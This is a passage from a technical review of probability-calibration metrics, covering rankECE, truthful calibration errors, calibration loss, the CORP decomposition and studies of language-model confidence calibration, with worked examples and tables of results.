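If two independent cases have the same score, the expected product of their errors is exactly $(C-S)^2$, because the chance parts of the errors are unrelated and average out. Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same score, so the metric estimates the squared calibration error. Cases with tied scores go in random order.

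The expected rankECE is 0 when every score is 0.5. When the scores are 0.499 and 0.501, with 500 cases of each kind, it is 0.248, against a true squared calibration error of 0.249. The rankECE reproduces the jump, as a good estimate of the squared calibration error should.

The expected rankECE never exceeds the squared calibration error and falls below it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $V$ is the sum of all the rises and falls of the gap $C-S$ along the scale. Chatterjee and Barber demonstrate the advantage over bins with a calibration curve that alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score, which gives a squared calibration error of 0.04. If the curve completes 100 such cycles, ten bins can capture at most 0.004 of this 0.04, while the expected rankECE on 10,000 cases is at least 0.032. With far more cycles than cases, the rankECE fails too.

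The comparison covered nine simulated calibration curves and four pretrained language models that judged whether Amazon and Yelp reviews were positive. The rankECE was consistently closer to the squared calibration error than binned versions that used four different rules for choosing the number of bins. However, the binned versions had no bias correction, and the reference value for the reviews was itself a bias-corrected binned ECE, computed on 50,000 reviews.

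The rankECE's low bias comes with higher variance. It behaves like a metric with two cases per bin, and for calibrated forecasts near 0.5 its standard deviation is $0.25/\sqrt n$. With 800 cases this is 0.009, about six times that of the bias-corrected squared ECE with ten bins. A uniform gap of 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the squared error, which would be too small to detect against that noise. The rankECE is better when errors might cancel inside bins, and the corrected binned version is better when the calibration curve is smooth.

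### Why no sample size is always enough

For any fixed forecaster, the rankECE approaches the squared calibration error as the test set grows. But without assumptions about the calibration curve, no estimator is guaranteed to reach a given accuracy at a given sample size. Chatterjee and Barber prove this by adapting a proof by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates that compares two possible data distributions.

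In one world, all scores are different but very close to 0.5, and every outcome is a fair coin toss. The forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, so the squared calibration error is nearly 0. In a second world, every case comes from a fixed list of a billion cases drawn from the first, with their scores and outcomes recorded. Each score belongs to one entry with a fixed outcome, so the calibration curve is 0 or 1 at every score, and the squared calibration error is about 0.25.

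An evaluator with 1,000 test cases has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of drawing the same entry twice. Without a repeat, the data follow the same distribution in both worlds, so any estimator gives nearly the same average answer in both. The true values are 0.25 apart, so the answer is wrong by at least about 0.125 in one of the worlds. The same argument applies to any larger test set if the list is long enough. For scores around another value $c$, the unavoidable error is $c(1-c)/2$.

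The second world is a much larger version of the 0.499/0.501 example, since tiny differences between scores reveal the outcomes. Its gap $C-S$ rises and falls hundreds of millions of times, so a limit on $V$ rules it out. Models with smooth or steadily rising calibration curves satisfy such a limit, which is why evaluators can still estimate calibration error in ordinary applications.

### Why continuity does not bring a metric closer to the truth

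If the scores in the original example move gradually from 0.5 for everyone to the true probabilities, 0 for A and 1 for B, the forecasts improve at every step.

| Scores (A, B) | True squared error | True calibration error (L1) | Distance from calibration | Smooth calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.499, 0.501 | 0.249 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
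| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two continuous calibration metrics change gradually, but over the first half of the sequence of forecasts they get worse while the forecasts get better. The true calibration error jumps once, at the start, and then ranks all the remaining forecasts correctly.

The smooth calibration error misses most of the true squared error because it reflects only what could be repaired by an adjustment that moves nearby scores by nearly the same amount. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that such an adjustment improves the Brier score by at most twice the smooth calibration error. For the scores 0.499 and 0.501, that limit is 0.001, although unrestricted recalibration would remove the whole squared error of 0.249.

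Błasiok and colleagues compared existing metrics by whether they are continuous and whether they are zero for every calibrated forecaster. The smooth calibration error meets both criteria, as does MMCE, a training penalty that Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain introduced in 2018. The ECE, the binned ECE and the cumulative metric of Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues are zero for calibrated forecasters but are not continuous. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are continuous but can be nonzero for a calibrated forecaster.

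The Brier score can follow the true squared error because it does not give zero to every calibrated forecaster. Any metric that did would give the same value to the first and last rows of the table, a forecaster who knows nothing about the cases and one who knows every outcome. The Brier score gives them 0.25 and 0. It also cannot jump, because moving the forecasts by 0.001 on average changes it by at most 0.002.

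## Forecasters who can lower their ECE by hiding what they know

A metric is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected value on a finite test set by reporting them. The Brier score is truthful because it is a proper scoring rule, but the ECE is not truthful, and a forecaster can often lower it by reporting less than they know.

In the simulated population from the experiment with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the true probabilities average 0.512. Suppose three forecasters know these probabilities and forecast the same 2,000 cases. One reports the true probabilities, and each of the other two gives a single score to every case.

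| Forecaster | Expected ECE, ten equal-count bins | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the true probabilities | 0.027 | 0.236 |
| Says 0.512 every time | 0.009 | 0.250 |
| Says 0.53 every time | 0.019 | 0.250 |

A constant forecaster's cases all fall in one bin, while the truthful forecaster's fill ten, so the constant forecaster's ECE has a noise floor lower by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$. Even the forecaster who is 0.018 too high every time gets a lower ECE than the truthful one. The truthful forecaster has the best Brier score, and its lead of 0.014 is more than five times the noise in a paired comparison of this size.

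If the constant score equals the average of the truthful scores, the constant forecaster's ECE is never higher than the truthful forecaster's. It equals the ECE the truthful scores would get in a single bin, and merging bins never raises the ECE. The two ECEs are equal only if all ten bins err in the same direction, which happens in about 1 of 512 test sets. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, for any scores and outcomes, replacing every score with the average score also never raises the ECE without bins, the smooth calibration error or the distance from calibration.

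A developer who chooses between well-calibrated models by their ECE will tend to pick the one whose scores fall into the fewest bins, even if nobody is being dishonest.

### Making the noise independent of the bins

The squared version of the ECE has the same flaw, because noise inflates it in proportion to the number of occupied bins. It sums $\tfrac{n_b}{n}g_b^2$ over the bins, where $g_b$ is the gap in bin $b$. Noise adds about $p(1-p)/n_b$ to each squared gap, so after weighting, each occupied bin adds about $p(1-p)/n$, however many cases it holds.

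Hartline and colleagues square the weight as well:

$$\text{truthful error} = \sum_b \Big(\frac{n_b}{n}\Big)^2 g_b^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_b\Big(\sum_{i\in b}(S_i-Y_i)\Big)^2 .$$

The variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, so each case now adds $Q_i(1-Q_i)/n^2$ in whichever bin it falls. The expected value is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_b\Big(\sum_{i\in b}(S_i-Q_i)\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i Q_i(1-Q_i).$$

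The second part does not depend on the scores, like the irreducible term of the Brier score. The first part is zero when every score is the true probability, so no other scores can do better. The proof works for any binning method that does not use the outcomes.

Equal-count bins all have the same weight, so the ordinary squared ECE is already truthful if it splits tied scores between bins at random. In the example, random splitting puts the constant forecaster's 2,000 identical scores into ten bins of 200. It also raises the ordinary ECE with absolute gaps from 0.009 to 0.028 for the forecaster who says 0.512, which removes nearly all of the advantage. The advantage returns if the code keeps tied scores together.

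Hartline and colleagues' main proposal, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), cuts the scale into two bins, computes the truthful error for them, and averages this error over all possible cuts. ATB is truthful, and it cannot jump, because moving the scores by 0.001 on average changes it by at most 0.006. For the scores 0.499 and 0.501 in the example with two kinds of case, ATB is about 0.00025 with unlimited data, while the ECE is 0.499.

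A truthful metric must also separate good forecasts from bad ones, because a metric that always returned zero would be perfectly truthful, as Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, which introduced the requirement. Hartline and colleagues prove that, as the test set grows, the ATB approaches zero for calibrated forecasters and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. The Brier score does not approach zero for calibrated forecasters.

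### Does a truthful error rank the better-informed forecaster first?

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the truthful error to more than two classes and examines how it ranks forecasters. One forecaster dominates another if someone could produce the second's forecasts from the first's without knowing anything more about the outcomes. In the invented town, the informed forecaster dominates the constant one, since anyone can replace forecasts of 0.75 and 0.25 with 0.5.

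If two forecasters are calibrated and one dominates the other, a truthful error is provably never higher in expectation for the dominating forecaster. Once we know the dominating forecaster's scores, the other's scores add no information about the outcomes. The dominating scores are therefore the true probabilities given both sets of forecasts, and the other scores are a misreport. Because the error is truthful, the misreport cannot have a lower expected error.

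For calibrated forecasters, the expected truthful error is exactly the expected Brier score divided by $n$. In the example with 2,000 cases, that is $0.236/2000$ for the true probabilities and $0.250/2000$ for the forecaster who always says 0.512, so the truthful error ranks them correctly on average. In a single test set, though, the constant forecaster gets the lower truthful error about two thirds of the time if its cases share one bin, because its error is usually small and occasionally very large. The Brier score almost never ranks them in the wrong order with 2,000 cases.

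The ranking can also reverse when the better-informed forecaster is only slightly miscalibrated. If its scores are too high by $\delta$ in all ten bins, the truthful error multiplied by $n$ rises by $n\delta^2/10$. With 2,000 cases, this cancels the lead of 0.014 once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.008, and the threshold is even lower for larger test sets. The Brier score would keep the better-informed forecaster ahead up to a $\delta$ of about 0.12. Lu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only nearly calibrated models, and that language models may not be nearly calibrated after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

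Their experiments used photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They trained nine kinds of image classifier, saved versions throughout training, applied temperature scaling to each version using 5,000 images, and evaluated it on another 5,000. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the classification error, for 40 training runs of one small network.

| Metric | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
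|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ECE | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Truthful confidence error | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Truthful class-by-class error | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With five bins, the confidence ECE tended to be higher for the more accurate versions, while both truthful errors still tended to be lower for them. Across all nine kinds of network, the ECE's correlation fell less, from 0.97 with 2,000 bins to 0.60 with five. The correlation for the truthful confidence error fell from 1.00 to 0.75, and for the truthful class-by-class error from 0.99 to 0.87.

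Lu and colleagues conclude that the reversal is an artefact of an untruthful metric. But the near-perfect correlations with 2,000 bins have a simpler explanation. Each bin then holds two or three images on average, and with only one case per bin the truthful error for yes/no events is the Brier score divided by $n$. With 2,000 bins the ordinary ECE is mostly noise, and the noise is smaller for accurate, confident networks. With five bins there is little noise, so the ECE may correctly show that the more accurate versions were less well calibrated after temperature scaling. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right because the true probabilities are unknown. Truthful errors did follow accuracy more consistently, but this doesn't show that they estimate calibration error better.

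The confidence version needs a correction because a model can lower its error by changing which answer counts as its top one. Suppose there are ten classes, and in every case one of them has a true probability of 0.5. A truthful model has a confidence of 0.5, and noise gives it an expected error of $0.25/n$. A model that hides what it knows reports 0.1 for every class, and the tie is broken by taking, say, the first-listed class as its top answer. If that answer is right 10% of the time, the model's expected error is only $0.09/n$. Lu and colleagues add the share of wrong top answers divided by $n$, which raises the two values to $0.75/n$ and $0.99/n$, so the truthful model has the lower error.

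### Forecasts made one after another

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast has more ways to lower the ECE. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) repeat a 300-day example in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. Rain is a fair coin toss on the first 100 days, impossible on the next 100 and certain on the last 100. Suppose it rains on 57 of the first 100 days. An honest forecaster, who says 0.5, then 0, then 1, has an ECE of $\tfrac13 \times 0.07 = 0.023$. Another forecaster, having seen those 57 rainy days, makes the same forecasts but says 0.5 on 14 of the days when rain is impossible. It rains on 57 of the 114 days when this forecaster says 0.5, so the ECE is exactly 0. The 14 false forecasts raise the Brier score by 0.012.

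Gokul and colleagues prove that, in the sequential setting, no metric can both remove this temptation completely and distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters on long records. Their simplest case has ten days with a 50% chance of rain, followed by ten days when rain is certain. Once in 1,024 times, the first ten days are all dry. An honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 0.5 with no rain and looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps saying 0.5 on the rainy days has rain on 10 of 20 days and looks perfectly calibrated. A longer proof covers metrics that take the order of the days into account.

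But the remaining incentive can be extremely small. Gokul and colleagues take a metric such as the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for sampling noise, replace negative results with zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. On long records, honest forecasts then score within a tiny fraction of the best achievable value.

Combining many truthful scores does not always produce a truthful metric. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) discusses U-calibration, which takes the worst case over all proper scoring rules. Honest forecasts are best under each rule separately, but not under the worst case.

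### The loss that recalibration removes

An evaluator can also start with a proper scoring rule and measure how much of the score is due to miscalibration. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Luciana Ferrer and Daniel Ramos call this figure the calibration loss:

$$\text{calibration loss} = \text{score before recalibration} - \text{score after recalibration}.$$

The calibration loss divided by the Brier score before recalibration is the share of the score that a developer could remove by recalibrating. For the overconfident scores with $\gamma = 3$, perfect recalibration lowers the expected Brier score from 0.260 to 0.236, so the calibration loss is 0.024, or 9% of the original score.

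In practice, the result depends on the recalibration function. Ferrer and Ramos tested several on 400 simulated cases with known probabilities. When histogram binning was fitted by cross-validation, on different cases from those it was scored on, it gave perfect forecasts a negative calibration loss because its noisy fitted frequencies made the forecasts worse. When it was fitted and scored on the same cases, it showed miscalibration that did not exist. A simpler function, which multiplies the log-probabilities by a constant and adds another constant for each class, worked well with both ways of fitting. The test was easy for this function because it could exactly undo the simulated distortions. With ten classes, temperature scaling missed most of the error in forecasts that assumed the wrong class frequencies, because it cannot shift probability from one class to another.

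On real data, the calibration loss and the ECE sometimes gave very different results. One system judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker, with about 2% of cases in the rarer class. Its logarithmic loss was almost twice that of always forecasting the class frequencies, and recalibration removed 99.6% of that loss. Yet its ECE was only 0.086 and its confidence ECE 0.018. The average gap was small, but the system gave very low probabilities to some outcomes that occurred, which the logarithmic loss penalizes heavily.

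In another case, an image classifier for CIFAR-100 had a confidence ECE of 0.056, but recalibration lowered its logarithmic loss by only 0.8%. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that the model was very well calibrated, though they acknowledge that their recalibration function may have been too simple. An overly simple function is the better explanation, because the ECE after recalibration was still 0.050, far above the noise expected with 10,000 images, so most of the miscalibration of the top answers remained.

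### Splitting the Brier score with isotonic regression

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) introduces CORP, a method that always recalibrates with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. It starts with each distinct score in its own bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the event frequency falls from one to the next, so the evaluator doesn't choose the number of bins. The fitted function is the best possible for every proper scoring rule at once, among functions that never fall.

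CORP then splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Miscalibration is how much isotonic recalibration lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty is the Brier score of always forecasting the observed frequency, and discrimination is how far the recalibrated forecasts' score falls below that. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier score of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, on 92 days in 2016 into these three parts.

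| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Weather model, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The raw weather model did worse than always forecasting the observed frequency, but it distinguished rainy from dry days better than past frequencies did. Its problem was miscalibration, which a correction can reduce. The corrected model and the logistic regression were almost equally miscalibrated, so the regression's better Brier score came from better discrimination.

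Because CORP fits and evaluates the function on the same cases, its miscalibration term is positive even for perfect forecasts. For $n$ different scores, the term's expected value is at least about $p(1-p)$ times $(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)/n$. With 92 days and $p(1-p)$ around 0.2, this lower bound is about 0.011. The values of 0.017 to 0.022 in the table are therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but the weather model's 0.066 is much larger than noise would explain.

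Isotonic regression also cannot represent a calibration curve that falls. The muddled forecaster's events happen in 62% of cases at a score of 0.52 and 48% at 0.58, so isotonic regression merges the two scores. With unlimited data, CORP would report a miscalibration of about 0.005, half the true squared calibration error of 0.01.

When the calibration curve never falls, the two methods err in opposite directions on average. The calibration loss on held-out cases is at most the true squared calibration error, because no fitted function can have a lower expected Brier score than the calibration curve. The isotonic estimate is at least the true value, because the step function scores at least as well as the curve on the cases used to fit it. Calculating both with the Brier score gives a range that should usually contain the true value, apart from sampling noise.

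Neither CORP's miscalibration term nor the held-out calibration loss measures how much a forecaster knows. In the example with 2,000 cases, the miscalibration term is about 0.0001 for the forecaster who says 0.512 and at least 0.001 for the truthful one, while the held-out loss is close to zero for both.

### Should evaluators report calibration metrics at all?

Ferrer and Ramos argue that developers should use calibration metrics only to decide whether a model needs recalibration. They say good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful forecasts, and that evaluators should compare models with proper scoring rules. They see no practical reason to report the calibration of a model that nobody can change.

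Their results for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 support the argument about comparisons. A small network had a confidence ECE of 0.008 after recalibration, and a larger network had one of 0.032 without recalibration. Choosing by ECE would have favored the small network, although the larger one made better forecasts by logarithmic loss (0.092 against 0.101, each as a share of the loss from always forecasting the class frequencies).

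The same result shows why a developer needs a separate calibration figure. Recalibrating the larger network lowered its loss from 0.092 to 0.074, but the original loss alone would not have revealed that this improvement was possible. Ferrer and Ramos agree with this use of a calibration figure. Similarly, the Niamey forecasts' Brier score of 0.266 does not show whether a developer should discard the weather model or correct it.

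Different proper scoring rules can also lead to different conclusions about which model is better. In one of Ferrer and Ramos's simulations, an overconfident model and a perfectly calibrated model with harder cases had the same logarithmic loss, but the overconfident model had the better Brier score. The Brier score gives less weight than the logarithmic loss to errors in probabilities near 0 and 1, so Ferrer and Ramos recommend the logarithmic loss when such probabilities matter.

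The disagreement is about people who have to use a model as it is. Dimitriadis and colleagues call calibration a key requirement for any probability forecast, and Hartline and colleagues value it because it lets people take a forecast at face value. Ferrer and Ramos partly agree. They show that when a model is perfectly calibrated, taking its scores at face value gives the best decisions anyone can make from the scores alone.

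A proper score does not show whether events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time. In the invented town, the exaggerating forecaster is worth consulting, but it rains on only 75% of the days when he says 80%, and a farmer who knew that could plan accordingly. An ECE of 0.05 would give the farmer the typical size of the error but not its direction. The calibration curve shows both.

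## Tabular classifiers and language models, whose true probabilities are unknown

In most applications nobody knows the true probabilities, so evaluators have only the metrics, which may disagree. The decompositions from the simulations still help explain these disagreements. For language models, researchers can also estimate some true probabilities by asking the model the same question many times.

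### Twenty-one classifiers and five recalibration methods

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 kinds of classifier on 30 yes/no tasks with tabular data from fields such as finance and health care. They used five-fold cross-validation, then repeated the tests with five recalibration methods.

Besides Platt scaling and isotonic regression, they used beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve. Venn–Abers fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the event had happened and once as if it had not, and combines the two results. Pearsonify puts an interval around each score and converts the interval back to a single number. The table shows the average change from the same classifier without recalibration.

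| Method | Logarithmic loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | −4.1% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | lower |
| Isotonic regression | slightly higher | −3.7% |
| Pearsonify | much higher | higher |

Isotonic regression improves the Brier score almost as much as beta calibration does, but it worsens the logarithmic loss, probably because it gives some cases scores of exactly 0 or 1. If none of the 50 lowest-scoring cases in the held-out data had the event, isotonic regression gives a score of 0 to any new case in that range. If the event then happens, the Brier penalty is 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite, or very large if the software replaces 0 with a tiny number. Venn–Abers gives a new case that scores below all 50 a probability of 1/52, or 0.019. If the event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.96 and the logarithmic penalty is 3.95.

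### Spiegelhalter's Z

The benchmark also used Spiegelhalter's Z, a statistic from 1986 that compares the Brier score with the value it would have on average if every score were the true probability. For one case, the difference is

$$(Y-S)^2 - S(1-S) = (Y-S)(1-2S),$$

and Z is the sum of these differences divided by its standard deviation for perfect forecasts:

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i (Y_i-S_i)(1-2S_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2S_i)^2\,S_i(1-S_i)}}.$$

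Perfect forecasts give a Z between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of test sets. The statistic needs no bins, but it measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, not its size. For the exaggerating forecaster in the invented town, who says 0.8 and 0.2 when the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, Z averages $0.125\sqrt n$ over $n$ days, which is 1.25 for 100 days and 12.5 for 10,000.

*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) describes Z as mainly a test of whether the average score matches the event frequency. This is true when all the scores are well below 0.5, because the factor $1-2S$ is then positive for every case. But the factor changes sign at 0.5, so errors in the same direction can cancel when scores fall on both sides of it. In the second town, where the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 were always 0.1 too high, the average difference is +0.06 on westerly days and −0.06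 on easterly days, so Z averages zero.

The class prior gives every case the event frequency in the training data. In this benchmark it had the best average rank of the 21 classifiers by the size of Z, 2.07, but its average rank by AUC was 20.53. It also had the best average rank on the Estimated Calibration Index, 3.16. Manokhin and Grønhaug note that a constant forecast can do well on the ECE and similar metrics.

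The test design makes this result almost inevitable. The researchers gave every part of a dataset nearly the same event frequency, so the class prior almost exactly matched the frequency in the test cases and its Z was close to zero. The Z of the true probabilities would still vary by chance, with an average absolute value of 0.8, so ranking by Z would put the class prior ahead of them.

Z and the Brier score also disagreed about recalibration. Manokhin reports how Venn–Abers changed XGBoost and two similar programs.

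| Average change | CatBoost | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Z | −32.4% | −77.2% | −85.6% |
| Brier score | +2.2% | −1.5% | −5.0% |
| Logarithmic loss | +2.1% | −6.5% | −12.6% |

XGBoost's scores were badly miscalibrated, with an average Z of 8.70, and recalibration improved every measure. CatBoost's average Z was 1.88 before recalibration, which brought it closer to zero but made the forecasts worse by both proper scoring rules. Manokhin concludes that recalibrating an already well-calibrated model adds noise. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge another possible cause. Recalibration needs held-out data, so the recalibrated CatBoost learned from fewer cases, which could increase its grouping loss.

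### First by ECE and last by Brier score

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by applying every recalibration method to the same stored predictions. The table shows four of the 19 methods it tested on 832 pairs of a classifier and a yes/no dataset. Negative changes are improvements, and the ranks include the original scores as a twentieth entry.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in ECE (15 bins) | Change in logarithmic loss |
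|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling (a smooth curve) | −0.0036 (1st) | −0.009 (13th) | −0.013 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.0023 (12th) | −0.018 (5th) | +0.162 |
| Platt scaling followed by binning | +0.0032 (19th) | −0.023 (3rd) | −0.007 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | +0.0044 (20th) | −0.024 (1st) | +0.125 |

Histogram binning was thus the best method by ECE and the worst by Brier score. Giving every case in a bin the same score creates grouping loss. Suppose that a tenth of the cases have calibrated scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Putting them in one bin adds $0.6^2/12 = 0.03$ to their average squared error, or 0.003 to the overall Brier score. The ECE doesn't measure this loss, and its noise floor falls because the merged scores occupy fewer bins. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by the improvement in Brier score and report the ECE only as a diagnostic.

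The average changes in Brier score are uncertain because the datasets differ greatly. But binning methods also did worse than the original scores when compared on the same predictions.

### When the event is "this answer is correct"

A language model can output a confidence, such as 90%, with each answer. The forecast event is then "this answer is correct", which depends on the model. Two models that answer the same questions are therefore forecasting different events, and their Brier scores have different irreducible terms.

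Two prompts can lead the same model to different answers, so their confidences can refer to different events. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared asking a model to state its confidence with reading it from the probabilities of the answer options, using multiple-choice questions in African languages. The two prompts led to the same option on only 73% of the questions, so the paper scored each confidence on whether the answer from the same prompt was correct. The ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for the option probabilities. Stated confidence was also worse on the questions where both prompts led to the same answer, so the different answers do not explain the whole gap.

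The simplest case is a model that states the same confidence $c$ every time and is right with accuracy $a$. All its answers fall in one bin, so with unlimited data

$$\text{ECE} = |c-a|.$$

The Brier penalty is $(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $c^2$ for a wrong one, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill |
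|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0925 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

B ranks first on ECE because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but A ranks first on the Brier score because its answers are usually right. The Brier scores differ by 0.1575, with $a(1-a)$ contributing 0.16 in A's favor and calibration contributing 0.0025 in B's favor. Dividing by $a(1-a)$ to get the skill score removes the effect of accuracy and puts B first.

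Neither confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this "bucket collapse".

Brier scores of different models are comparable on yes/no questions about the world, even when the models give different answers and so attach their confidence to different events. If a model gives rain a probability $p$ and answers "no", its confidence in that answer is $1-p$, and the answer is correct when it doesn't rain ($Y=0$). The squared error is $((1-p)-(1-Y))^2 = (p-Y)^2$, the same as for the forecast of rain.

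Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE, 0.120, while GPT-5.2-XHigh had an ECE of 0.395 with comparable accuracy. Only one model had a positive Brier skill score, meaning that it did better than always forecasting the base rate. An ECE of 0.395 nearly guarantees a poor Brier score. If the average gap between forecast and observed frequency is 0.395, the average squared gap is at least 0.156, and the randomness of the outcomes adds to that. Always forecasting the base rate scores at most 0.25.

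### Confidence in round numbers

In *Rescaling confidence*, six language models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 to express their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions, GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and the two LLaMA-4 models most often gave 90.

With ten bins of equal width, a confidence of 90% falls on a bin edge, so the ECE depends on which bin the code puts it in. Suppose a model states 90% for half of its answers and gets 80% of them right, and states 95% for the other half and gets all of them right. If the code puts 90% in the lower bin, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.075. If it puts 90% in the same bin as 95%, the average confidence is 0.925, the accuracy is 0.90, and the ECE is 0.025. The Brier score is the same either way.

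At a confidence of 100%, the calibration gap equals the share of wrong answers. The average Brier penalty equals the same share, because the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Overconfidence and underconfidence also cannot cancel out in a bin that contains only such answers, since a confidence of 100% can never be too low.

Some studies report only one calibration metric. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured 30 open-weight models with ECE-sweep and found that instruction tuning worsened their calibration. ECE alone cannot show whether the tuned models' confidence also became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

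### Three confidence signals for the same answers

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three confidence signals in small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions: the model's stated confidence, chosen from five labels such as "fairly confident"; the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations; and the agreement among ten sampled answers. The researchers had all three signals for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

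| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Squared calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The two metrics rank the signals in opposite orders. Stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never exceeded 0.5 after recalibration. It was therefore well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement had twice the discrimination, which outweighed its larger calibration error.

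All three signals refer to the same answers, so the 0.025 gap in Brier score between stated confidence and agreement estimates the gap in their squared errors against the true probabilities. If the two signals typically differ by 0.3, chance would move this gap by about 0.008. The ECEs of stated confidence and the probe are less informative, because 842 perfectly calibrated forecasts could have an ECE of up to about 0.04 from noise alone. Recalibrating the agreement signal could lower its Brier score by up to another 0.008, but recalibration could not supply the discrimination that stated confidence lacks.

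The stated numbers also depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Under this scoring, answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right exceeds 2/3, so a model should never pass if its stated confidence of 90 or higher is accurate. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or higher.

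### Estimating the true chance with 100 answers

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true probabilities by having three open-weight models answer each question 100 times. It takes the share of a model's answers that are correct, $\hat\mu$, as the chance that the model answers correctly. With 100 answers, sampling error adds at most 0.0025 to the measured squared error.

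They call the average of $(S-\hat\mu)^2$ a Brier score, but it is the true squared error. As with rain forecasts, this equals the expected ordinary Brier score minus the irreducible term.

The irreducible term is the average of $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)$. It can be calculated from one of their baselines, which gives each question a random confidence between 0 and 1 and has an expected squared error of 1/3 minus that term. Subtracting the published baselines from 1/3 gives irreducible terms between 0.014, for gpt-oss-20b on school arithmetic (GSM8K), and 0.122, for Qwen3-8B on difficult science questions (GPQA). Ordinary Brier scores could therefore differ by more than 0.1 between two models whose confidences were equally close to the truth.

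On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the stated confidence of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had a true squared error of 0.184 after recalibration with isotonic regression. The probability that the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether it could answer the question had an error of 0.170 without recalibration.

Grouping loss explains most of both errors. Recalibrating the "Yes" probability lowered its squared error only to 0.167, while a probe of the model's activations had an error of 0.110 because it better separated easy questions from hard ones.

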